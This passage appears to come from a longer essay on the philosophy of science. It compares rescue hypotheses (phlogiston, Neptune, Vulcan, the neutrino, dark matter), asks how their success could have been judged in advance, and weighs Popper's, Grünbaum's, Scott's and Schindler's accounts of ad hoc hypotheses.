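The letters stand for ingredients rather than fixed quantities. The same bookkeeping covers calcination. If M is a metal, then

M + (W − φ) = (M − φ) + W

On the left, the metal absorbs oxygen, as Lavoisier said. On the right, it loses phlogiston and absorbs water. The ingredients and the total weight are the same, so weighing the calx cannot show which account is right. Cavendish wrote that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which opinion was truer. He kept phlogiston because he thought it explained everything at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did. He also thought that plants, being so varied, should be more complex than the water and gases they produce when burned, but admitted that this might not persuade many people.

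Priestley at first accepted that water was a compound, then changed his mind. In *Experiments and Observations Relating to the Principle of Acidity* (1788), he described exploding hydrogen and oxygen in a vessel. He expected at least a grain of water but found about a quarter of a grain, along with nitric acid. He concluded that every gas already contains water and that nobody had ever made or decomposed water. He ruled out nitrogen as the source of the acid because he thought the explosion didn't affect it, although Cavendish's matched mixtures had shown otherwise four years earlier.

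By then the versions of the theory contradicted one another.

| | What is hydrogen? | What makes a calx heavier? | What happens when hydrogen burns in oxygen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirwan | Phlogiston | Fixed air or water | They form water or fixed air, depending on the temperature |
| Cavendish, 1784 | Probably water with phlogiston | Oxygen, or water in exchange for phlogiston | Both turn into water |
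| Priestley, 1788 | Water with phlogiston | Mostly water | They release water they already contained, and form an acid |
| Lavoisier | An element, combined with heat | Oxygen | They combine to form water |

### Kirwan surrenders

Kirwan's version was the easiest to test. He held that phlogiston was hydrogen and that fixed air was oxygen combined with phlogiston, so burning hydrogen in oxygen should sometimes produce fixed air. Cavendish had looked for fixed air by exploding hydrogen over limewater, which fixed air turns cloudy. He saw no cloud with common air and a very slight one with oxygen, but that cloud appeared at once and spread evenly, whereas fixed air clouds limewater gradually from the surface. Within weeks Kirwan, in *Remarks on Mr. Cavendish's Experiments on Air*, told the Royal Society that he could not entirely agree with Cavendish.

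Priestley got plenty of fixed air by heating iron filings with a mercury calx, which at first seemed to prove Kirwan right. But iron often contains carbon, which combines with oxygen to form fixed air. Chang notes that later chemists could get no fixed air from a calx unless it contained carbon.

One of the better arguments in Kirwan's *Essay on Phlogiston* (1787) concerned an experiment in which Lavoisier passed water through a red-hot gun barrel and collected hydrogen. Lavoisier said that the iron had taken oxygen from the water. Kirwan answered that the water had joined the iron and driven out its phlogiston. He pointed out that Lavoisier's own table ranked charcoal above iron in its attraction for oxygen, yet iron produces hydrogen from water at ordinary temperatures and charcoal does not, even in boiling water.

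Marie-Anne Paulze Lavoisier translated Kirwan's book into French, and the French chemists added replies to it. Antoine Lavoisier objected that Kirwan had not shown that sulphur contains hydrogen, and argued that fixed air comes from burning charcoal in oxygen. Kirwan defended himself in a new edition in 1789 but had given up by 1791. Stewart quotes his letter to the chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet, in which he says he is laying down his arms because no reliable experiment shows pure hydrogen producing fixed air. He offered to write a refutation of his own book.

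### How strong was Lavoisier's case?

Kirwan gave up the phlogiston theory, but that did not refute Cavendish's version, which never required hydrogen to form fixed air. This is one of Chang's main objections to the standard account that the evidence of the 1780s overwhelmed phlogiston. Kitcher, whom Chang considers that account's most successful defender, shows in detail how Kirwan's theory became tangled, but does not assess the theory Cavendish published in 1784.

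Chang also argues that historians excuse Lavoisier's failures too easily. Lavoisier chose the name "oxygen", meaning "acid-former", because he believed that all acids contain it. He therefore expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, repeatedly tried to find one, and failed to notice that it produced water. He changed his account only after Cavendish's experiments, so his explanation of water began as an ad hoc rescue. He also predicted that chemists would extract oxygen from hydrochloric acid, which contains none.

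Lavoisier's theory of heat had similar trouble. He thought that oxygen gas contains a fluid called caloric, and that burning releases it as heat when the oxygen becomes part of a solid or liquid. But charcoal gives off heat when it burns, even though the product is a gas. Gunpowder burns without any oxygen gas around it, and in a 1778 memoir Lavoisier had placed its oxygen in the nitre, a solid. On his theory, that oxygen should have had little caloric left to release.

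Musgrave defends the standard account by arguing that phlogiston theory stopped producing successful new predictions after 1783, while Lavoisier's programme continued to. His example is the prediction from Lavoisier's theory that iron filings left in water should rust and release hydrogen, as they do. Chang answers that Cavendish's theory implies the same result, since the iron would give its phlogiston to the water. Another defender, Andrew Pyle, argues that Lavoisier explained burning with three ingredients, while the compromise theories needed four. Chang replies that Lavoisier's list of elements also included a substance of light, so the number depends on how the ingredients are counted.

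Chang makes a good case that no single experiment settled the matter. But Cavendish's phlogiston theory is still open to objection, because it matched Lavoisier's by redescribing each result, and Chang credits it with no successful new prediction that Lavoisier's lacked. Cavendish also conceded that he knew no way to transfer phlogiston between bodies and be sure that water had not moved too, so experimenters could not check what phlogiston added to the explanation.

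Priestley wrote in 1788 that chemists had "almost universally abandoned" phlogiston. Chang lists many who had not, including James Watt and several German chemists, and others who accepted oxygen but kept phlogiston. In 1800, experimenters who split water with the newly invented battery were surprised that hydrogen and oxygen appeared at wires almost two inches apart. The German physicist Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that water was an element after all, and that each kind of electricity combined with it to make one of the gases. This was close to Cavendish's view, with negative electricity in place of phlogiston.

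Humphry Davy later showed that hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, which ended Lavoisier's theory of acids but did not bring phlogiston back. Chang argues that this was because chemists increasingly thought of substances as combinations of stable parts with definite weights. They could drop Lavoisier's ideas about acids and heat and keep his account of which substances combine with which, but phlogiston had no settled place in this scheme.

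Some writers think that chemistry lost something when it dropped phlogiston. Shimi, in *Lost in Innovation*, quotes the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who pointed out in 1926 that a burning substance does give something up, namely electrons. Free electrons also explain why metals resemble one another, which phlogiston had explained and Lavoisier's theory had not. Shimi concludes that Lavoisier's followers delayed the understanding of electrons and chemical energy by decades. Phlogiston does resemble electrons in these ways, but Shimi does not identify a discovery that chemists would have made sooner. The resemblance also did not help anyone in the 1780s choose between versions of the phlogiston theory, including one in which phlogiston was hydrogen.

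### Did phlogiston forbid anything?

Phlogiston has become a stock example of an explanation that fits any result. Critics say that chemists never used it to predict one. In their account, chemists watched a flame go out in a closed jar and then said that the air was full of phlogiston, but could have explained any other outcome just as easily.

Phlogiston's defenders sometimes fitted the theory to results after the fact. Priestley found oxygen first and worked out its phlogiston content afterwards, and Lavoisier complained that phlogiston changed its form whenever its defenders needed it to. But several versions of the theory made predictions that could fail. If hydrogen was phlogiston, it had to turn a calx into metal, and it did. If hydrogen was pure phlogiston and nothing left the calx, the metal could not weigh less than the calx, but Priestley's iron did. Kirwan's theory required hydrogen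 to produce fixed air, and he gave the theory up because he could not show that it did.

The criticism applies better to the word "phlogiston" than to any one of these theories. Marie-Anne Lavoisier wrote in her preface to Kirwan's book that some chemists, "while they retained the word Phlogiston, concluded by giving it another signification." Popper later listed such changes of meaning among the ways to protect a theory from a failed prediction. When Priestley's iron lost weight, he gave up the claim that hydrogen was pure phlogiston but still used phlogiston to explain how the calx had become metal.

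## Which features separated the successes from the failures before the outcome was known?

Neptune and the neutrino turned out to exist, and Vulcan and phlogiston did not. Le Verrier, Pauli and Priestley could not know this in advance, and neither could the colleagues who had to decide whether to believe them. Six features of a rescue might have helped them decide:

- An independent test checks the rescue against evidence other than the anomaly that prompted it.
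- Specificity is how exactly the rescue says what people should find, where and in what amount.
- Room to hide is how likely past observers were to miss the proposed thing if it existed.
- Fit with other evidence is whether the rescue leaves the theory's other successful predictions intact.
- Cost to the theory is how much of the original claim the rescue gives up.
- Conduct after failed searches is whether defenders drop or weaken a rescue when its tests fail, or reshape it to fit.

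The table rates five rescues on these features. Two of the rescues are repairs to the phlogiston theory. Kirwan claimed that phlogiston is hydrogen, and Cavendish proposed that a metal gives up phlogiston and takes in water. The ratings are judgments based on the histories of the cases and do not come from any historian or philosopher. They use only what people knew at the date in each heading, except in the last row, which also covers what defenders did later, while the dispute was still open.

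| | Neptune, August 1846 | Vulcan, early 1860 | Neutrino, 1934 | Hydrogen as phlogiston, 1783 | Cavendish's phlogiston, 1784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test | Easy, with a telescope | Easy, at transits and eclipses | Indirect only | Easy, with a balance | None that he knew of |
| Specificity | High: position, mass and size | Low from Mercury's motion; a rough orbit from one sighting | High: shape of the spectrum, chance of a reaction | High: a known gas with a known weight | Low: no amounts |
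| Room to hide | Large | Small for a planet, larger for a swarm | Almost unlimited | Small | Unlimited |
| Fit with other evidence | Good | Good, as far as anyone knew | Good | Poor without a further repair | Good |
| Cost to the theory | None to the law of gravity | None to the law of gravity | None to conservation of energy | Small | Large |
| Conduct after failed searches | No search had failed | Le Verrier kept changing the orbit | Early searches found nothing, as Fermi's theory implied they would | Kirwan gave up; Priestley redefined hydrogen | No search was possible |

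### Testable but wrong

Vulcan was at least as testable as Neptune. Galle needed a good telescope, a clear night and a new chart to find Neptune, whereas Vulcan should have crossed the Sun about three times every two years, where anyone watching for sunspots could have seen it. Kirwan's claim was also easy to test, because chemists could collect hydrogen and weigh it. Pauli's particle was much harder to test. In 1930 he could offer little more than a prediction about where the beta spectrum stops, and in 1934 Bethe and Peierls declared the particle impossible to detect. A ranking by testability would have put the neutrino behind Vulcan and Kirwan's claim, both of which failed.

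Popper required a good rescue to increase the theory's content as well as be testable. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, explains why the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought that Popper's definitions could not show such an increase even for Neptune. If a theory's content is everything that follows from it, the repaired theory has more content only if it implies everything the old one did and something else. But the old system implied that Uranus was the outermost planet, and the new one implied that it was not, so neither set of consequences contains the other. The same is true whenever a rescue contradicts the auxiliary hypothesis it replaces.

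Worrall still thinks Popper's idea is partly right, but adds that some of the new predictions must also prove correct. This requirement helps only once the results are in, and early results can mislead. Before Neptune was observed on 23 September 1846, the hypothesis that it existed had passed no significant independent test. Kirwan's hypothesis that hydrogen was phlogiston had passed an impressive one in 1783, when Priestley's red lead absorbed the gas and turned into metal. Judging only by the tests passed, a neutral observer would have been more confident that hydrogen was phlogiston than that Neptune existed.

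### An unexplored region

Astronomers had another reason to take a planet beyond Uranus seriously, which was that they had hardly any evidence against one. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, makes this case in detail. As before, let T be the theory, here Newton's law of gravitation, and A the auxiliary hypotheses. In June 1846 Le Verrier showed that no orbit would fit the observations of Uranus if only the known bodies were pulling on it, so T and A could not both be true. Two arguments were then available:

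- T and A are not both true, but A is true, so T is false.
- T and A are not both true, but T is true, so A is false.

Both are valid, so the choice depends on whether T or A has better support. Newton's law had a great deal of support. Smith's *Closing the Loop* describes how eighteenth-century astronomers came to test it on the small departures of planets and moons from Kepler's simple orbits. The departures they derived from the theory closely matched those they observed.

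A included the assumption that no unknown body was noticeably pulling on Uranus. Bamford points out that this assumption was merely convenient and that nobody had tested it. He therefore rejects Popper's description of Uranus's motion as a *prima facie* refutation of Newton's theory, meaning one that stands unless someone answers it.

As evidence, he notes that astronomers could already rule out an unknown planet in several places. A planet near Saturn would have disturbed Saturn's orbit, and so would one far beyond Uranus, because it would have needed an enormous mass to affect Uranus at all. A planet close to Uranus would have produced the wrong kind of disturbance. This left a belt at a moderate distance beyond Uranus, which nobody had searched for a planet before 1845.

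Bamford thinks astronomers were unlikely to find Neptune by chance. Uranus is just visible to the naked eye, yet astronomers used telescopes for more than a century and a half before Herschel recognised it. A more distant planet would be fainter, and Neptune is about a sixth as bright as Uranus. An observer would also have to distinguish it from far more stars, since about 41,000 are brighter than the eighth magnitude and only about 4,850 are brighter than the sixth.

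Most observers also used a method that made planets hard to tell from stars. They fixed the telescope in one direction and timed the stars as they drifted past. On the night in 1756 when Tobias Mayer recorded Uranus, he measured about a hundred stars in less than three and a half hours. He could have discovered that one of them moved only by comparing his figures with those from another night.

From 1801 some astronomers looked for moving objects, the asteroids. But Heinrich Olbers, who found two of the first four, concentrated on two patches of sky away from the ecliptic, the line along which the major planets travel. The Berlin charts that later searchers used would have covered less than half of the ecliptic even when complete. A fast-moving asteroid would soon have moved into a charted area, but Neptune covers less than a ninth of its path in fifteen years.

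None of this made a planet likely, but Bamford distinguishes believing a hypothesis from supposing it in order to test it. Someone with a faulty appliance may sensibly check the wiring first, even if the fault is probably elsewhere, because the check is quick and reliable. Searching for the planet with a telescope was the same kind of check. Even an astronomer who hoped to overthrow Newton's law would have had to look for the planet, because the case against the law would remain weak until someone had ruled a planet out.

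Bamford also imagines a history in which Uranus was half an orbit behind its actual position in 1781 and some of the old sightings were missing. Its departures from its predicted orbit would then have become obvious only in the 1870s. Astronomers had found more than 150 asteroids by 1875, most of them much fainter than Neptune, and about 300 by 1890. If they had kept finding such faint objects without coming across a planet, the assumption that no such planet existed would have had real support, and by about 1900 Uranus might have been a serious threat to Newton's law. How easily a proposed object could have gone unseen therefore depends on how thoroughly people have already searched.

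### How much does a missing sighting count?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes this exact. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that something is four times as likely to be true as false. If nobody has seen the proposed body, then

odds afterwards = odds before × P(no sighting if it exists) / P(no sighting if it does not)

If there are no false reports, the denominator is 1. The figures below are invented for illustration and start from even odds.

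| Chance that past observers would have seen the body if it existed | Odds are multiplied by | Even odds become | Probability that it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 to 10 | 47% |

The lack of a sighting cuts the odds tenfold in the first row but hardly changes them in the last. Davis's small early tank belongs with the last row, so his reviewer was right to dismiss its result.

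The relevant probability is that observers would have recognised the body, which can be much lower than the probability that they would have recorded it. APS News' *September 23, 1846* (2020) adds John Herschel, in 1830, to the list of people who saw Neptune without recognising it. Nobody knew about these sightings before the discovery, but astronomers knew that their predecessors had recorded Uranus about twenty times without recognising it. In 1846 that was good evidence that observers could have overlooked another planet too.

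### Was the space inside Mercury's orbit different?

Bamford's argument is about Uranus, but we can also ask how well supported the assumption of no unknown planet was for Mercury. Astronomers knew much more about the region near Mercury than about the region beyond Uranus, and Le Verrier himself said that people should already have noticed a single large planet there. The assumption that no such planet existed was therefore much better supported than the assumption that nothing lay beyond Uranus.

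Schwabe's observations show how strong this evidence was. On the orbit Le Verrier later calculated, Vulcan would have made about 25 transits during the years Schwabe watched the Sun. Many would have happened at night or behind cloud. If, again for illustration, Schwabe had only one chance in ten of catching each transit, the probability of missing all 25 would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. That would cut the odds on Vulcan about fourteenfold before anyone had announced a date for a transit.

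A defender could object that these chances were not independent. If Vulcan's disc was too small for Schwabe's telescope, he would have missed every transit for the same reason, and 25 failures would count for little more than one. But a planet that small would have been too light to explain Mercury's motion, since even Lescarbault's object had only about a twenty-fifth of the mass that Le Verrier needed.

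Lescarbault's report is harder to weigh, because the rule above assumes no false sightings. A reported sighting raises the odds that a planet exists only to the extent that the report is more likely if the planet exists than if it doesn't. The Sun often has small dark spots, and amateurs often misjudge what they see, so false reports were likely whether or not Vulcan existed.

Le Verrier preferred a ring of small bodies to a single planet, and a ring had more room to hide. Astronomers had found new asteroids every year since 1847, so in 1859 it was reasonable to suppose that there were others near the Sun, hidden by its glare. Vulcan's low rating for room to hide in the table therefore applies only to the planet. Astronomers had no good reason to reject the ring on this criterion, and the Lick photographs still could not exclude it in 1908.

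Neptune's discovery also gave them a reason to be hopeful. Afterwards, the German astronomer Johann Encke wrote to Le Verrier that his name would be forever linked with "the most outstanding conceivable proof of the validity of universal gravitation". Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*, which quotes the letter, suggests that people learned from Neptune to trust the theory of gravity. Bamford thinks it is often sensible to tackle a new anomaly the way a similar one was solved. But someone so impressed by Neptune that they gave a new planet odds of 4 to 1 should still have lowered them to 2 to 5, or 29%, after observers failed to see it, if they accepted that a real planet had a 90% chance of being seen.

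### A particle that nobody could expect to see

The neutrino's rating for how easily it could have escaped detection depends heavily on the date. In 1930, Pauli's estimate of its penetrating power implied that perhaps a metre of solid material would stop it, and he admitted that someone would probably have noticed it already. On this feature, his proposal was then not much better than Vulcan. Four years later, Bethe and Peierls estimated that stopping a neutrino would take 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid material.

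Fermi's theory implied that Pauli's particle was about 10¹⁹ times harder to stop than first estimated. A hostile critic could have said that Pauli's supporters made this change to protect his hypothesis, but physicists could test Fermi's theory in other ways, whereas no theory implied Le Verrier's swarm.

When a proposed entity would be hard to detect, failing to detect it is little or no evidence against it, but it is never evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, the failure multiplies the odds that the entity exists by at most 1. Cavendish's phlogiston could have escaped detection as easily as the neutrino. But the neutrino also led to new predictions, such as Wick's about nuclei that absorb electrons, while Cavendish's phlogiston led to none that Lavoisier's theory didn't also make.

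### Removing one anomaly and creating another

Conflict with other evidence did more than any other feature to eliminate rescues in these histories. A heavier Venus would have tilted the Earth's axis too quickly, Hall's law of gravity disagreed with the Moon's motion, and a cooler Sun disagreed with the vibrations of the Sun's surface. Each proposal removed one anomaly but created another, which scientists could discover without waiting for a better theory.

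The swarm inside Mercury's orbit eventually failed in the same way. It gets a good rating in the table because Le Verrier had chosen its mass to leave Venus and the Earth almost undisturbed. In 1895 Newcomb found that it conflicted with the observed motion of Venus. Astronomers therefore had a strong reason to doubt the swarm twenty years before Einstein explained Mercury's motion, although they had found no reason to doubt it when they judged it by its room to hide.

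Kirwan's proposal that phlogiston was hydrogen had a problem of this kind from the start. As long as phlogiston had no known weight, chemists could be vague about why a calx is heavier than its metal. Hydrogen has weight, so a metal that loses it should become lighter. Kirwan had to add that the metal absorbs fixed air or water at the same time, and this second repair needed its own evidence. Some chemists would rate the fit as good, because Priestley's red lead did absorb hydrogen. But in 1783 Priestley had not yet managed to weigh the lead this produced, and when he weighed iron two years later, the result counted against the proposal.

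The Neptune and neutrino hypotheses needed no such additions. A planet at a moderate distance beyond Uranus would explain the anomaly without noticeably disturbing Saturn. The neutrino preserved conservation of energy and, after physicists revised their picture of the nucleus in 1932, conservation of angular momentum.

Good fit is weaker evidence when defenders can adjust a rescue to obtain it. Seeliger could arrange his dust clouds to suit the planets, and Cavendish could redescribe every result in terms of water and phlogiston. Specific claims fail quickly when they are false and deserve more confidence when they succeed. Galle's discovery was so convincing because Le Verrier had specified a small part of the sky to search. Specificity doesn't make a rescue more likely to be true, however, since Hall's law was exact to eight decimal places and still wrong.

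### Does it help to ask whether a rescue is ad hoc?

Philosophers have usually asked of these cases whether the rescue is ad hoc, but they disagree even about Vulcan. Gershman (2018) says an ad hoc hypothesis misled Le Verrier in that case, while Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, lists both Vulcan and Neptune as rescues that do not seem ad hoc.

The philosopher Grünbaum concluded in 1976 that a hypothesis introduced to rescue a theory can be testable and still ad hoc, if its testable consequences have no support at the time or have already turned out to be false. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, objects that this criterion wrongly counts the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc, since it had no independent support until Galle saw the planet. He cites the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, who found no evidence that astronomers had thought the hypothesis ad hoc or unsound.

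Grünbaum's criterion also does badly as a forecast. In 1783 it would have favoured Kirwan's claim that phlogiston was hydrogen, because of Priestley's experiment. In 1930 it would also have favoured Pauli's particle, but because of the spin of nitrogen-14, which turned out to have a different explanation. The criterion is more useful if its two conditions are considered separately. In August 1846 the claim that a planet lay beyond Uranus was untested, whereas in 1860 Schwabe's observations already counted against the claim that a planet regularly crossed the Sun.

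One of the dozen conditions in Leplin's own account is that the theory faces other problems that people have good reason to connect with the anomaly. Schindler objects that defenders of a theory could give an ad hoc explanation of an anomaly even if it were the theory's only one. The condition also gives mixed results on the historical cases. By 1895 it counted against Vulcan, because Newcomb had found unexplained motions in the orbits of Venus and Mars too. But in 1930 it counted against the neutrino as well, when physicists had several puzzles about the nucleus, including how it could hold electrons, which Pauli's particle did not explain.

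Scott has a more formal test. She takes the theory's core and auxiliary hypotheses and removes the auxiliaries that conflict with the new evidence or with the proposed rescue. The rescue is not ad hoc if what remains, together with the evidence, implies it or makes it highly probable. Otherwise, accepting it over another rescue is arbitrary. Her example is Franciscus Linus, a seventeenth-century scholar who denied that a vacuum was possible. When mercury sank in a sealed tube and left a gap at the top, he said that an invisible material filled the gap. Tiny holes in the glass or vapour from the mercury would have fitted his theory just as well.

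Scott thinks Neptune passes this test because Newton's laws imply a mass at a specific place. But Bamford, criticising a similar claim by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, points out that many different planets could have caused the errors in Uranus's motion. Mercury's motion left even more possibilities open, since it fixed only the product of the unseen mass and the square of its distance. Scott also requires scientists to cross out all the auxiliaries that together conflict with the evidence, because choosing among them would be arbitrary. For Uranus, these would include the assumptions that the observations were accurate and that no other forces were acting. Without them, Newton's laws do not imply a planet, so on a strict reading her test makes Neptune ad hoc.

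Schindler proposes that a rescue is ad hoc when neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good theoretical reason to believe it. His example is that Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the centre, stipulated that the two planets' circles stay in line with the Sun. Copernicus's system needs no such stipulation, because both planets orbit inside the Earth's path.

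On this account Neptune was never ad hoc, because Newtonian mechanics and the discrepancies in Uranus's motion gave good reason to expect another planet. But Newtonian mechanics gave the same kind of reason to expect Vulcan, so coherence with the theory does not separate the two. Coherence does explain what was odd about Hall's law, since nothing in physics suggested that gravity should weaken with the power 2.00000016 of the distance. Schindler does not offer his account as a guide to which rescues will turn out to be true. He counts Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts as ad hoc, although it was correct and became the basis of quantum physics. Scott disagrees with him about Planck too, arguing that the data left Planck no other choice.

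None of these accounts gives much weight to whether people should already have seen the proposed object, although this was the clearest difference between Neptune and a single planet inside Mercury's orbit. Schindler could perhaps count this as background knowledge. Even then, someone judging Vulcan in 1860 would have learned more from Schwabe's notebooks than from deciding whether to call the hypothesis ad hoc.

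### When to stop

The size of the change a rescue made to a theory did not predict whether the rescue would succeed, and neither did its supporters' conduct after failed searches. The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both left the law of gravity unchanged, but only Neptune was found. The correct explanation for the shortage of solar neutrinos required physicists to give up the assumption that neutrinos have no mass. The size of the change still matters because it shows how much of the original theory a successful rescue would save. If Cavendish had been right, phlogiston would have survived, but metals would still have absorbed oxygen, as Lavoisier said.

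Good conduct does not guarantee being right. Meitner and Kirwan behaved well by giving up explanations that had failed their tests, but those explanations were still wrong. Davis stood by his measurements and Bahcall by his solar model for decades, and both were right. Their persistence differed from Le Verrier's stubbornness because Davis had tested his method and other scientists had tested the solar model.

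The missed transits, not Le Verrier's response to them, made Vulcan less likely to exist. But by adjusting the orbit after each one, he could treat the failure as evidence against one set of dates and never against the planet. This also made any later success less impressive, since someone who keeps announcing new dates will eventually name one on which an observer reports a strange spot on the Sun.

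The number of times supporters of a research programme change their explanation is a poor guide to whether they are right. Astronomers went through at least five other explanations for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions before they found Neptune. They made progress because they discarded explanations that failed and kept measuring the errors. Mayer (2012), writing on the blog Why Evolution Is True, gives a sound warning that a programme is degenerating if its supporters do nothing but move from one escape to another.

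Scott points out that when theory and evidence conflict, scientists can also leave the conflict unresolved for a while, and can investigate a possible explanation without accepting it. Newcomb came close to doing this with Mercury. He rejected the explanations that failed his tests, accepted Hall's law only provisionally, and published a figure for the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion, with its uncertainty. Einstein used that figure in 1915 to check general relativity.

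## How far can a few famous cases guide disputes about AI?

Neptune and Vulcan are famous because of how their stories ended. Anomalies with dull explanations attract less attention. The last irregularities in Uranus's motion, for example, disappeared in 1993 when Standish used a better mass for Neptune. Bucher and Ni (2015), in *General relativity and cosmology*, point out that a gravitational anomaly need not mean either unseen matter or a new law. An unexplained change in the Moon's orbit turned out to be caused by the tides that the Moon raises on the Earth.

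People who know only the famous cases may therefore consider too few explanations. *Search for a Solution of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2007) compared a small unexplained acceleration of the Pioneer spacecraft with the cases of Neptune and Vulcan. Neither precedent suggested the actual cause, which was that the spacecraft radiated more heat in one direction.

A small set of cases also makes it easy to find meaningless patterns. The earlier table rated five rescues, two of them successful, on six features. If someone had filled it in by tossing coins, there would have been about a 17% chance that at least one feature favoured both successes and none of the failures. In the actual table, no single feature separates the cases that cleanly, and combinations of features that do are even easier to find by chance.

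Hindsight also affects which evidence people remember. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light predicted a bright spot at the center of a round object's shadow. The spot was there, and the story became a standard example of successful prediction. But Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, recounts Worrall's argument that the French Academy's prize committee was more impressed by Fresnel's explanation of patterns everyone already knew.

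### Were the early Copernicans lucky?

Some people who backed the right theory may have had poor reasons for it. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, and by 1600 Kepler and Galileo had accepted it. Many historians and philosophers think neither had good enough evidence at the time. Crupi (2023) sets out the argument for this view in *The case of early Copernicanism* and then disputes it.

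The argument is that, with suitable auxiliary hypotheses, astronomers could derive every major known fact about the heavens from either a Sun-centred or an Earth-centred system, so the observations could not favour either one. Simplicity did not settle the matter, because Copernicus still needed many small extra circles to get the planets' positions right. Duhem concluded that logic was on the side of Cardinal Bellarmine and Pope Urban VIII, not Kepler and Galileo.

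Crupi replies that this compares complete systems, which astronomers had already adjusted to fit the observations. He compares the core claims instead. On his test, an observed fact F strongly supports a theory T if there is another observed fact E such that:

- F follows from T and E together.
- F does not follow from T alone.
- E and F are logically independent.

For example, astronomers sometimes see Mars at a right angle to the Sun. In Copernicus's system, this means Mars orbits outside the Earth. The Earth moves faster and overtakes Mars when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky, so Mars should appear to move backwards at that time, and it does. The core claims of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system do not imply this, even with the same observation. Ptolemy's followers could derive it only from their full system, with its circles already adjusted. Crupi lists nine facts that support Copernicus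 in this way, all known long before 1543.

Crupi's conclusion depends on which claims belong to a theory's core. Tycho Brahe proposed that the Sun circles the Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. Crupi treats this as a minor variant of Ptolemy's system, since a planet can follow the same path around the Earth in both. But if Tycho's supporters counted "the other planets circle the Sun" as a core claim, they could explain the backward motion of Mars much as Copernicus did. Crupi's case is therefore stronger against Ptolemy than against Tycho.

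Crupi also raises a difficulty for his own view. Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew all nine facts. If those facts were such good evidence, it is odd that the Greeks rejected it. Crupi's preferred answer comes from the historian Lucio Russo, who thinks later Greek astronomers did accept the system, in works that are now lost. Russo's evidence includes a passage where the Roman writer Seneca reports that planets only seem to move backwards, as ships under full sail can seem to stand still.

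Crupi admits that Russo's view is far from the mainstream, and he calls his own use of it a "rescue strategy." The view is hard to refute because almost no astronomical writing survives from the period.

Whether or not Copernicus is an example, luck of this kind does occur. Anyone who believed in Pauli's particle because of the spin of nitrogen-14 was lucky in this way. The success of a rescue is therefore weak evidence that its early supporters judged well.

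### What scientists think about prediction

Schindler tried to avoid the problems of case studies by asking scientists directly. He surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all of whom had a doctorate or were studying for one. He recruited them through email lists, social media and heads of departments. In separate questions, he asked them what kind of evidence better supports a theory and what they thought about the use of ad hoc hypotheses.

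| | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better evidence for a theory** | | | |
| New phenomena it correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Known phenomena it explains | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| **Ad hoc hypotheses** | | | |
| Scientists should never use them | 26.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| Acceptable in some circumstances | 54.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
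| Nothing to worry about | 19.6% | 12.5% | 19.8% |

Respondents who chose "some circumstances" could say which ones. Scientists often mentioned cases where the hypothesis helps develop a new theory, is testable, is only temporary or has no alternative. Some would accept an ad hoc hypothesis if its author openly called it one.

Schindler also asked how to recognise an ad hoc hypothesis, apart from its purpose of saving a theory. The most popular answer in all three groups was that it has no independent empirical support, and about 60% of the natural scientists agreed. Respondents disagreed most with Popper's original answer, that such a hypothesis cannot be tested.

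Only a slim majority of natural scientists favoured prediction. With 214 respondents, the margin of error is nearly seven percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below half. The gap between natural and social scientists is too large to be a sampling accident, but the natural scientists were about nine years younger on average, and age may explain part of the gap. Schindler acknowledges that people interested in such questions may have been more likely to respond, and that scientists may not do what they say.

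The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show whether theories that made successful predictions more often turned out to be true. It does show that scientists disagree about the value of prediction, and that its value may depend on the field. Schindler suggests that social scientists may value prediction less because they study complex systems whose causes are hard to separate. Alignment researchers also study complex systems, but they can intervene in them far more freely than social scientists can in theirs.

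Schindler's main argument for prediction doesn't depend on the survey. Someone who already knows a result can adjust a theory to fit it, and outsiders often can't tell whether they have. Nobody can adjust a theory to fit a result that doesn't exist yet.

### Is dark matter another Neptune or another Vulcan?

An open dispute in physics shows how people use the famous cases when they don't know the outcome. By Newton's law, a star at distance r from the centre of a galaxy should orbit at speed v = √(GM/r), where M is the mass inside its orbit. Far from the centre, there is little more visible matter to add to M, so the speed should fall with distance, but it stays roughly constant. Most physicists conclude that galaxies contain a great deal of unseen "dark matter."

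In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. In his theory, called MOND (modified Newtonian dynamics), the usual F = ma becomes F = ma²/a₀ when accelerations are far below a₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. For a circular orbit, a = v²/r, so

GmM/r² = m(v²/r)²/a₀, and therefore v⁴ = GMa₀

The distance cancels out, so the speed stays constant. The formula also says how that speed depends on the galaxy's visible mass.

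Physicists on both sides of the debate between dark matter and modified gravity cite Neptune and Vulcan. Cirelli, Strumia and Zupan (2024) describe both cases in *Dark Matter*, and so does *Illuminating Light Dark Matter with Fixed-Target Experiments* (2026). *New effective theories of gravitation and their phenomenological consequences* (2021), a work on modified gravity, also uses both. De Rújula (2021), in *The Dark Side of the Universe*, asks whether dark matter will resemble Neptune or Vulcan and leaves the question open.

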